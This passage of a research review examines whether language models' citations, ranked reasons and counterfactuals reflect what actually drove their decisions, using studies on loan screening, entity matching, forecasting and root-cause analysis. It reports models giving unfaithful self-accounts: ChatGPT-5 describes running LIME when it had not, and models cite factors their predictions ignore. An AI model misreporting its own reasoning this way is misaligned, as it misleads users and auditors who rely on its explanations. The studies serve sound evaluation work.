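van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The internal state at the answer itself was not among the most important factors. They conclude that a citation can come from a simple matching process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

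A related experiment counts against the idea that a model answers first and then searches the documents for agreement. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (*Context or Knowledge*, 2026) asked four OLMo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whether an answer they had just given came from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the model's report. But when the researchers copied in the internal state that another run built up while processing the same question and answer, the report always matched the copied state.

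So the models' reports depended on a trace of the earlier processing. Afendulev and colleagues caution that this trace may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. A name match of the kind van Dort and Heuss found could leave such a trace.

### What the tests imply for frontier models

None of these experiments measures how often the strongest current models post-rationalize their citations. The planting and swapping tests covered open models with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, the largest of which dates from 2024. The reinforcement learning result comes from three agents built on one 7-billion-parameter model, while frontier models may also have been rewarded for good citations.

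Extrapolating these results to larger models is risky. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, probably because they store more facts, but the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, was also much better at flagging the false dates. In 26% of cases, it gave the false date, added the one it remembered and said the source looked wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once. Frontier models may detect even more of the edits, which would make swapping tests harder to interpret. Still, both tests only require editing the documents, so researchers could run them on many commercial models.

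The closest evidence on frontier models concerns suggestions from users. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on 1,708 questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer and told the model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four runs without it.

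Claude Opus 5.5 named 10% of the influential suggestions, Gemini 3.8 Flash named 1%, and GPT-5.5 named 55%. GPT-5.5 also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of case gives scores of 0.50 to 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50.

These results may not carry over to documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential suggestions from users, but 92% of influential answer keys in its instructions. An open model, Qwen3-8B, almost never reported following a user's suggestion, yet it tended to credit retrieved passages even when they had made no difference. Wrongly crediting a passage is the error that matters for citations, and the study did not test frontier models for it.

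### Who needs to know about dependence

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that influenced it. A reader who only wants to verify a claim needs only the first. If the cited document is reliable and states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it doesn't matter to her whether the document influenced the model's answer.

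An unfaithful citation, one whose source did not produce the answer, can be stronger evidence than a faithful one. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model independently corroborates the user's answer if it would have given that answer anyway. Likewise, a document may be a second source for an answer the model would have given without it, whereas an answer copied from the document adds no evidence beyond the document itself. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a passage which did not produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power".

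The main problem for the reader is which passages the model chooses to cite. Suppose three of five passages contradict the model's prior belief, and the model cites one of the two that agree with it. The citation is correct, but a reader who opens only that passage gets a false impression of the evidence.

Whether an answer depends on the cited source matters to anyone who has to predict or correct what a model does. Suppose a lender's policy caps card balances at 80% of the limit, and the screening model cites that policy whenever it rejects someone above the cap. If the model is actually applying a rule of thumb from its training, its citations will look correct until the lender raises the cap to 95%. The model may then keep rejecting applicants at 91%. An auditor could discover this in advance by changing the cap in a test copy of the policy and rerunning the same applications.

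Tracing an error also requires knowing what the answer depended on. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that when a model has misread a source, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, whereas a method that traces influence can find the misread passage. Similarly, a hospital that withdraws a faulty guideline has to find the answers that depended on it, including any that cited a different document.

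Some users need both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer with an AI-generated draft, who needs supporting sources to check that the draft follows local law and influential sources to learn which documents it borrows from.

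## Whether models rank their own reasons correctly

A loan applicant who receives three ranked reasons needs to know whether they are the right three and in the right order. Researchers can check both by changing one field in the application at a time and comparing the effects on the decision with the model's list.

### A test of top-three lists

In September 2026, Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY ran this test on two tasks with 100 made-up cases each. In the advisor task, a model reads a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and picks the best match from 13 financial advisors. In the prompt-risk task, the model reads an ordinary request that also contains three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to get a chatbot to break its rules), and rates the whole prompt from 1 (benign) to 5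 (critical). With each decision, the model ranks the three factors it says influenced the decision most, choosing from a fixed list of the 18 fields or eight kinds of risk.

The researchers measure a factor's necessity by replacing its field with a very different value (for example, changing the youngest age bracket to the oldest) or by deleting the risky passage. They measure its sufficiency by blanking the other 17 fields or deleting the other risky passages. They run each edited input three times and record how often the decision changes (for necessity) or stays the same (for sufficiency). Any change in the risk rating counts, even from 4 to 5.

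Suppose a model chooses an advisor for a client and cites the client's goals, age and assets as its reasons, in that order. Changing the goals changes its choice in all three runs, changing the assets changes it in two, and changing the age changes it in one. The measured order is therefore goals, assets, age. The model swapped the last two, so the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the measured one is 0.5. If changing the client's occupation also changes the choice in two runs, the model has left out a factor that mattered more than age.

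The table shows the average correlation between each model's order and the measured scores.

| Model | Advisor: necessity | Advisor: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
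| GPT-5.4, low | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| **Average** | **0.349** | **0.354** | **0.431** | **0.580** |

A random order would average 0, so the lists contain information about what the decisions depended on. But a model that gave the correct order in 35% of cases and a random order in the rest would also average 0.35.

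Pawar and colleagues count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. Counting GPT-5.4 once changes the averages only slightly, to 0.345 and 0.304 on the advisor measures and 0.439 and 0.594 on the risk measures. No family leads on every measure, since Gemini orders its reasons best in the risk task, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 each lead on one advisor measure.

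Small differences between models mean little because correlations over three items are coarse and ties are common. If two factors tie for the top score, a ranked list can score at most 0.87 under the usual treatment of ties. The averages also exclude cases in which all three factors tie, and the excluded cases differ between models.

### Choosing factors and ordering them

The correlations cover only the three factors the model cited, so Pawar and colleagues also checked whether any uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one.

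| | By necessity | By sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor choice | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Prompt risk | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The two tasks are not equally hard. An advisor list leaves out 15 fields, whereas a risk list leaves out at most one passage, unless the model cites a risk that isn't there. The lower rates for risk therefore don't show that models understand their risk ratings better.

The advisor rates are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. If no scores were tied, three fields chosen at random would be the top three only once in 816 tries. The comparison also uses the highest score among 15 uncited fields and the lowest among the three cited ones, so chance variation between runs produces some apparent omissions. Still, the omitted fields were often important. Changing the highest-scoring uncited field altered the choice of advisor 69.8% of the time, compared with 73.1%,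 58.3% and 48.2% for the fields cited first, second and third.

Many of these choices seem to have depended on more than three fields. The three cited fields had an average necessity score of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. A typical list therefore included three fields that mattered but omitted others that mattered about as much.

A longer list does not solve this. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every field for 40 clients, a field it had ranked below third scored higher than one of its top three in 55% of cases.

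Choosing which fields to cite and ordering them are separate skills. Claude Opus 4.6 left out a more necessary field for 51% of clients, and Sonnet 5 did so for 64%. But Sonnet 5 was much better at ordering the fields it cited, with a correlation of 0.57 versus 0.18 for Opus.

More reasoning also affected the two skills differently:

| GPT-5.4 reasoning effort | Left out a more sufficient factor: advisor | Left out a more sufficient factor: risk | Advisor order: necessity | Advisor order: sufficiency |
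|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Omissions fell with each increase in reasoning effort. The order of the reasons improved with a little reasoning, then stopped improving. In the risk task, it was slightly worse at high effort than with no reasoning. The drop in omissions is evidence against the view that the weakness persists when a model has more time to think. But reasoning also changes how a model decides. Omissions may have fallen because the model worked through a few main factors and made decisions that are easier to summarize, not because it got better at reporting its reasons.

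Models also seem better at identifying which evidence usually affects their answers than which evidence affected a particular answer. Across the 18 client fields, how often models cited a field correlated at 0.90 with how necessary it was on average. A model could produce this correlation by citing whatever usually matters in financial advice. Such a habit can mislead a reviewer who counts citations. In the risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings.

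### Saying what would have changed the answer

Instead of asking for a list, the applicant could ask the model what would have got her the loan. An answer such as "balances at 60% of your limits" is a *self-generated counterfactual*. It is valid if the model approves the altered application in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no smaller change would have worked.

Validity is easy to test, but minimality requires knowing exactly where the model's decision changes. To find this out, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used problems with only two to four fields, so they could ask seven models about every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per problem. In one problem, a model judges whether a house costs more than $1.5 million based on its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

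When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. In 46% of cases where it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A change that large reveals almost nothing about what the model classifies as expensive.

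When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. In a problem about income, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. No model found a smallest sufficient change more than 32% of the time in any of the three problems. Neither stronger models nor reasoning models were clearly better.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The models' thresholds were fairly stable, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed changes still failed under 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the problem for the best models, since o3 could always tell which of four houses was most similar to a given one. In the 30 reasoning transcripts they read, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared possible changes correctly but did not try to predict its own answers. Telling it to predict them raised validity only from 21% to 23%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier,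 but the reasoning results give little reason to expect that more thinking alone would fix the problem.

#### Matching records

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models decide whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera in two shops' catalogs. The models then scored each field's importance and wrote counterfactuals, which were edited versions of the records meant to change their own answer.

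Proposed edits to whole fields worked 63% to 81% of the time. Programs that search for an edit by repeatedly querying the model succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

To check the importance scores, Teofili and colleagues removed the fields a model had scored highest, then the next highest, and tracked how quickly its matching got worse. They summarized the decline by the area under the accuracy curve, which is small if accuracy drops early. The area was 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own scores and below 0.1 for scores computed by measuring the model's responses to edits. A gap was to be expected, because the model's own scores are in effect guesses about those responses.

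The models' rankings also changed with the prompt. Kendall correlation, another measure of rank agreement with a maximum of 1, was often between 0 and 0.5 across prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. When asked how it had produced its scores, ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, an algorithm that tests many altered inputs. It had not run LIME, and several of its responses stated that the numbers were only illustrative. Claude described a rule of thumb and said that it had not run the full algorithm.

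The lists were still useful as hints. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid that tests only the fields a model cites most often. It performed about as well as the full search with a fraction of the computation. When a record has few fields, this is only modest evidence of self-knowledge, because the hybrid starts with half of the fields.

#### Two pieces of evidence

Newer models have trouble even with only two pieces of evidence to compare. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that read both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. They were also shown only the summary or only the poster and had to predict what they would answer with both.

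Across models and conditions, supplying the missing item changed the answer for a median of 70.1% of films, while the models' median prediction was below 10%. The rate of change was high partly because any difference in the set of genres counted, such as adding "comedy" to "drama". The prompt may also have discouraged models from predicting a change, because it told them to repeat their answer if the missing item would add nothing. Removing this instruction for two of the models raised their median prediction from 10.3% to 32.0%, but they still predicted too little change in most settings with altered wording.

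When the models had both items, they also overestimated how often one alone would have been enough to produce the same answer. They indicated that only the plot summary would have been enough for 48.8% of films, but this was true for 25.5%. They indicated that neither item alone would have been enough for 14.3%, but the true figure was 38%. Javadov and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning, but two models gave similar results with it switched on.

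### When the prediction ignores the stated reason

A model's explanation can name a factor that should matter but that its prediction ignores. In *TimeLitmus*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in forecasts of share prices and road traffic. Ten models each received past measurements and a description of an event, such as a change in an analyst's recommendation or a road accident, then made a prediction and explained it.

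The researchers created pairs of cases in which they changed either the measurements or the event enough to change the correct prediction. In one pair, MiniMax-M3 was given the same falling share price with a downgrade in one case and an upgrade in the other. Its explanations correctly called the downgrade negative and the upgrade positive, yet it predicted a strong fall both times. Replacing the downgrade with an upgrade had made no difference to the prediction, although a reader of the second explanation would think the upgrade had counted in the share's favor.

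Gong and colleagues measured how often at least one explanation in a pair cited the changed factor. Among the pairs where it did, they measured how often both predictions were correct. They call this behavioral support for the explanation. These are the results for changes to past traffic measurements:

| Model | Cited the changed factor | Both predictions correct, if cited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 11.0% |
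| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-Plus | 98.5% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 21.6% |

The gap is large, but it overstates how unfaithful the explanations are, because the low figures also reflect poor forecasting. A model whose prediction responds to the changed factor still gets no credit unless both of its answers are right. The traffic task has three possible answers, so guessing would get both right in 11% of pairs, and several of the models did no better than that.

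The forecasting was difficult but possible. On a matched sample of pairs with altered traffic measurements, three people got both predictions right 46.7% of the time on average, and the best model did so 30.0% of the time. For share prices, the figures were 53.3% and 20.0%. The people's explanations were not scored, so this comparison can't show whether they would have a similar gap between their stated reasons and their behavior.

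Results were more mixed when the event changed. Nearly all the models cited the event almost every time, but in the share-price task, both predictions were correct in 61.3% of pairs for Qwen-Plus and only 5.0% for GPT-5.4.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

A flawed list of reasons can still be useful. Suppose the applicant's sister submits a similar application, but with lower card balances and more time in her job. If the letter helps someone predict how the lender's model will treat her application, it contains information about the model. An explanation that helps people make such predictions has *counterfactual simulatability*.

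*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates models' explanations in two ways. *Generality* is the range of new cases in which a reader can use the explanation to predict what the model will do, and *precision* is how often those predictions are right. "I rejected you because your balances are above 80%" is more general than "I rejected you because your balances are exactly 91%" because it covers more applicants.

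High precision alone does not show that the explanation helped, because the reader might have predicted the answers without it. Later studies therefore collect predictions with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this design with human readers as well as language models.

#### Evidence that explanations carry information

The largest recent study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs are records of real people, such as patients or bank customers, that differ in one or two fields. Five language models predicted each tested model's answer to the second case after seeing its answer to the first, with and without its explanation.

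The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalized gains of 11% to 37% and accuracy increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. An explanation could help just by teaching the reader about heart disease, so the researchers also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when they came from a stronger model. The original explanations therefore seem to have contained information specific to the model that wrote them, which is the best evidence here that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

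A model's explanation of its choice can be misleading. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rates they list range from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. In the income-prediction task, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the person's education had changed as when it had not. Changes in sex, race or age did not affect the rate. This suggests the models were struggling to describe how they used the most relevant facts more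 than they were hiding a bias.

These results are compatible with the poor rankings that Pawar and colleagues found. An explanation can improve a reader's predictions by naming a few relevant factors and which way they point, even if it puts them in the wrong order. Still, even the best explanations removed only about a third of the errors. Larger models did better in the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend, and more reasoning helped little.

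#### Reasons given before and after the answer

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of reading questions. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question in each pair.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
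| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence, found by experiment | 10 to 17 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Most influential word, found by experiment | −1 to 1 point |

Explanations written after the answer, like the loan letter, did poorly in this test. Step-by-step reasoning produced a large gain, but not all of it came from self-knowledge. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information that helped predict any model's answers about the same passage. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning also discusses the office or person that the second question asks about. Some of the gain may come from this overlap, which tells the reader little about how the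 model makes decisions.

### Explaining another model

A bank may use a language model only to explain the decisions of a conventional credit model. Because the language model didn't make those decisions, it can't draw on self-knowledge to explain them, and its performance is not evidence of how well it can explain its own decisions.

Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loan applications with 24 fields. When the prompt contained the credit model's ranking of the fields, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 responses, a field name that referred to the past two months instead of the past two years.

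The language models did much worse when they had to work out the ranking from the application, its outcome and the predicted risk of default. The table shows the share of the four fields they named that were in the credit model's top four. The simple credit model adds up weighted fields, and the complex one combines many decision trees.

| | Simple model | Simple, with two examples | Complex model | Complex, with two examples |
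|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Random choice | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the simple model. Geng and colleagues suggest that language models rely on general ideas about credit risk, which may not match what a particular credit model learned. A human expert would probably have the same trouble, because one application and one prediction show very little about a model's weights. Two worked examples helped more with the simple model, which applies the same weights to everyone.

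In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) studied grocery recommendations at Walmart. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated whether a customer would buy a product again and cited three of 28 facts about past purchases, such as how often the customer had bought it. The researchers then hid the cited facts from two conventional recommendation models to see whether those models' predictions got worse. This tests whether the facts help predict purchases, but not whether the language models' own estimates depended on them.

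The results differed between datasets. On data from Instacart, a grocery delivery service, hiding the facts that GPT-4o cited lowered the tree-based recommender's NDCG for its top three products by 0.036. Hiding facts chosen by a method designed for that recommender lowered it by 0.041, and hiding random facts had almost no effect. On a second public dataset, hiding GPT-4o's facts slightly improved the recommendations, so its choices were no better than random. Each dataset had only 100 test customers, so small differences may be due to chance.

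The wording of the explanations was much more reliable than the choice of facts. In 3,599 explanations for Instacart, 99.6% of the numbers agreed with the data, and 95.1% of the kinds of reason in the text matched the facts cited. But the text left out about a quarter of the kinds of reason the cited facts covered. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest letting conventional models rank the products, checking by experiment which facts matter, and using a language model only to put those facts into words.

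## Finding the cause of technical faults and failed agent runs

When an online shop stops taking orders, engineers look for the part that failed first. This is called root-cause analysis. A method for doing it takes the system's records and lists the suspect components, starting with the most likely. The right answer is easier to establish than a model's reasons for its own decision, because either an experimenter planted the fault or engineers confirmed it later.

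But the reference answer normally names only one component, so it can show whether a model's top-ranked cause is right but not whether the second is ranked correctly. Most of these tests also don't score the evidence a model cites, so they measure how well it finds causes more than how well it explains them.

### From an alert to a list of suspects

Large web applications consist of many small programs, known as services, that call each other over a network. Bi and colleagues, whose 90 failure cases appeared in the second section, follow one failure in an online shop built this way. The inventory service's network address stopped leading to any running program, so the cart service could no longer reach it, and the shop's front end began to show errors.

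Each method received the time of the trouble, a normal period before it, a list of components and the system's records. These included measurements such as error rates, log messages from each program, and traces that record which service called which. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna investigated by writing database queries:

1. It counted failing calls by service and found that cart was failing.
2. It searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections from cart to inventory.
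3. It counted the requests that inventory received. They had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault, and then to none.
4. It checked inventory's own logs and its place among the other services, then submitted inventory as the root cause.

A longer list based on this evidence would put inventory first, cart second and the front end third. Inventory comes first even though it produced no errors, because cart's many errors were a symptom.

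Several other methods got this case wrong. An agent called FoA followed a fixed procedure that doesn't include reading logs, and blamed cart. Another, mABC, traced the calls that each service received, so it missed a service that had stopped receiving any. Two statistical methods look for measurements that rise sharply, so they ranked inventory's request count, which had collapsed, second to last among 373 measurements.

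### Simple set-ups against specialized agents

Bi and colleagues compared three simple set-ups with five published agents for root-cause analysis and seven methods that use no language model. In the simplest set-up, a program selects records that look relevant and the model answers in a single call. In the other two, the model investigates without preset steps, using database queries in one and writing its own analysis programs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the other. The published agents follow some steps that were fixed in advance.

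| Method | First suspect correct |
|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% |
| Database queries | 72.8% |
| Single call | 65.3% |
| Best published agent (FoA) | 53.3% |
| Best method without a language model | 38.9% |
| Weakest published agent (mABC) | 15.6% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

The figures for language models are averages over GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, except that Codex and mABC each ran on only two. Every simple set-up scored higher than every published agent on each of the three models, so the ranking of the set-ups does not depend on one model.

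Bi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed steps, which can skip the decisive evidence, as FoA's did in the shop. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since they did not retest an agent without its fixed steps. Fixed steps can also work well when they suit the case. On the 17 cases that had every kind of record, FoA and Codex both reached 70.6%.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the set-up:

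| Model | Single call | Database queries | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

The models are in order of their score on a general intelligence index. Accuracy mostly rises with that score, except for Xiaomi's MiMo, which failed to finish some of the cases. This is good evidence that models get better at root-cause analysis as they improve generally, although the evidence is indirect because all six models date from 2026. The models come from three or four families, none of which seems stuck at a low level. Sol and Astra scored about the same with Codex, so the remaining cases may be unusually hard.

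Much of Sol's advantage over Luna was in consistency. Bi and colleagues ran both models three times on each case with database queries and with Codex. In about a third of the cases, Luna was right in some runs but not others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. The share of cases that each model solved at least once differed by only 2 to 7 percentage points. So Luna could find most of the causes that Sol found, but not reliably. Increasing the reasoning effort helped much less than using a stronger model. It added 2 to 4 points, and the runs took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

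### Causes that never reach the list

A wrong first suspect can mean that a method never considered the true cause, or that it considered the cause and ranked it too low. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, separate these two errors. Their program first picks up to 15 candidates by looking for large rises, early changes and switches between states. A language model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, then ranks them. The share of correct first suspects is a product of two rates:

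$$P(\text{cause first}) = P(\text{cause among the 15}) \times P(\text{cause first} \mid \text{cause among the 15})$$

They tested this on three physical systems with hundreds of sensors and on three web applications.

| System | Cause among the 15 | Ranked first, if among them | Ranked first overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water distribution | 64% | 52% | 33% |
| Water treatment | 67% | 32% | 21% |
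| Building heating and cooling | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Online Boutique | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Sock Shop | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Train Ticket | 91% | 72% | 65% |

In the web applications, the planted fault nearly always raises the faulty service's own measurements, so the cause is easy to retrieve. In the physical systems, the cause may be a valve that stays shut while other readings become abnormal. When the program looked only for large rises, it missed 53 causes in these systems, and in 43 of those cases the cause's own signal had not risen at all. The shop's inventory service was hard to find for the same reason.

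In the physical systems, the model ranked the cause first in only 24% to 52% of the cases where the cause was on the list, so even a perfect first stage would leave many errors. The statistical baseline, BARO, did worse. It scores every sensor, so its list almost always includes the cause, but it ranked the wrong sensor first 79% to 100% of the time. The language model's advantage was sometimes small, as on Sock Shop, where it scored 87.2% and BARO scored 85.6%.

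Results on one kind of system may not generalize to others. Bi and colleagues rebuilt this two-stage method and reproduced its scores on the web applications, but it found only 28.5% of the causes in their 90 mixed cases. The model is given only 15 candidates, so it can't identify the cause if the selection leaves it out.

#### What background knowledge adds

Muhammad and colleagues also gave the model a short document describing the system and how faults spread through it. This raised the share of correct first suspects from 15% to 28% for heating and cooling, but lowered it from 21% to 15% for water treatment.

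They then made sure the true cause was always on the list. With that change, the document improved the average score on all six systems, though on two of them the gain was within the variation between runs. For water treatment, the gain came mostly from 11 faults whose causes the first stage had missed. Over three runs on each of these faults, the model ranked the true cause first 0 times out of 33 without the document and 6 times out of 33 with it. In the normal test, these causes never reach the model, so the document can't help with them.

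That explains the missing benefit but not the whole drop. On the faults that the first stage had found, the model lost only 2 correct answers out of 72 when given the document, compared with 7 out of 108 in the normal test. With only 36 faults, some of the difference may be due to chance.

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) measures how much background knowledge helps in simple physics simulations. In one, a ball bounces on the ground, and at some point the program may change the ball's mass or bounciness, the air resistance, or gravity. The agent receives noisy measurements and must name the property that changed or answer that nothing did. It gives one answer per case instead of a ranking.

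The researchers tried to remove cases that no one could solve. For example, if the ball becomes less bouncy after its last bounce, the measurements contain no trace of the change. Few tests of root-cause analysis check so directly whether their cases can be solved. This check makes a wrong answer better evidence of a weakness in the agent.

| Model | Low noise | High noise | High noise, no background |
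|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 59.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.3% | 30.0% | not tested |
| Random choice | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

Without background, the agents had no description of the system and no names for the measurements or possible answers. They still had three solved examples of each answer, but these did little to make up for the missing information. When Bendinelli and colleagues restored the background and removed the examples instead, average accuracy rose slightly.

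This is strong evidence that models use what they know about a mechanism to find a cause, rather than merely matching patterns. It also means a low score may be due more to a missing description than to poor reasoning. The gaps between model families are harder to interpret because each model ran in a different agent program.

### Naming the cause and naming the evidence

Tacheny (2026), in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence*, scored models on the evidence as well as the cause. The test uses a digital twin (a data model that operators keep of their equipment) with technicians' notes attached to each component. In one scenario, a transaction service sporadically fails to write data. One note places an application server in rack RU-7. Another places a database in the same rack and mentions a faulty power unit there. The cause is the pair of components, and a model has to combine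 the notes to find it.

Four models investigated nine such scenarios ten times each. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every right item and no others, for both the cause and the evidence.

| Model | Right cause | Exactly the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 61% |

Haiku and Llama were more accurate on the evidence than on the cause, and the other two were almost equally accurate on both. This counts against the claim that models explain less accurately than they answer, at least when the evidence is a few short notes. Opus's three errors were also debatable, because it had included notes that placed other servers in different racks, which is a sensible way to rule those servers out.

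The test was small and, in some respects, easy. The shared database was at fault in every scenario, so a model that always blamed it would have named the right cause in eight of the nine. The instructions also required the models to read every note, and the evidence had no order, so the test can't show whether a model knows which note mattered most.

Models generally did worse when they had to combine evidence from several components. Tacheny's strictest score requires a run to identify the right components, type of cause and evidence. The models met this standard in 70% to 100% of runs when a single component held the decisive note. When the evidence was spread over several components, Opus met it in 90% of runs, Haiku in 63%, GPT-OSS in 27% and Llama in 10%. Alt and colleagues found a similar decline in fact-checking when a claim needed more sentences of evidence.

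### How the reasoning goes wrong

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (January 2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues list 16 errors that models make when they look for a root cause. They tested six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters on 300 faults in two web applications. Each model received alerts about unusual behavior and ranked three hypotheses about which component was at fault and what type of fault it was.

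The models beat chance but were often wrong. At best, their first suspect was correct 36% of the time in one application, compared with 10% for guessing, and 11% in the other, compared with 2% for guessing. These scores are much lower than those of the newer models in Bi and colleagues' study. The difference is consistent with models improving, but the two studies also used different cases and gave the models different access to the records.

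GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the investigations for the 16 errors. Four of them went with wrong answers most clearly:

- settling on one hypothesis too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence contradicted it

When one of these errors was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. The errors may not have caused the wrong answers, because a hard case could easily produce both.

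One error, blaming the component that reports a symptom, was associated with *more* correct answers. FoA made this error when it blamed cart. Riddell and colleagues attribute this odd result to the requirement to give three hypotheses. A model that is confident in its first hypothesis must still give two more, which are often weak. Asking for a ranked list can therefore lower the quality of the accompanying explanations.

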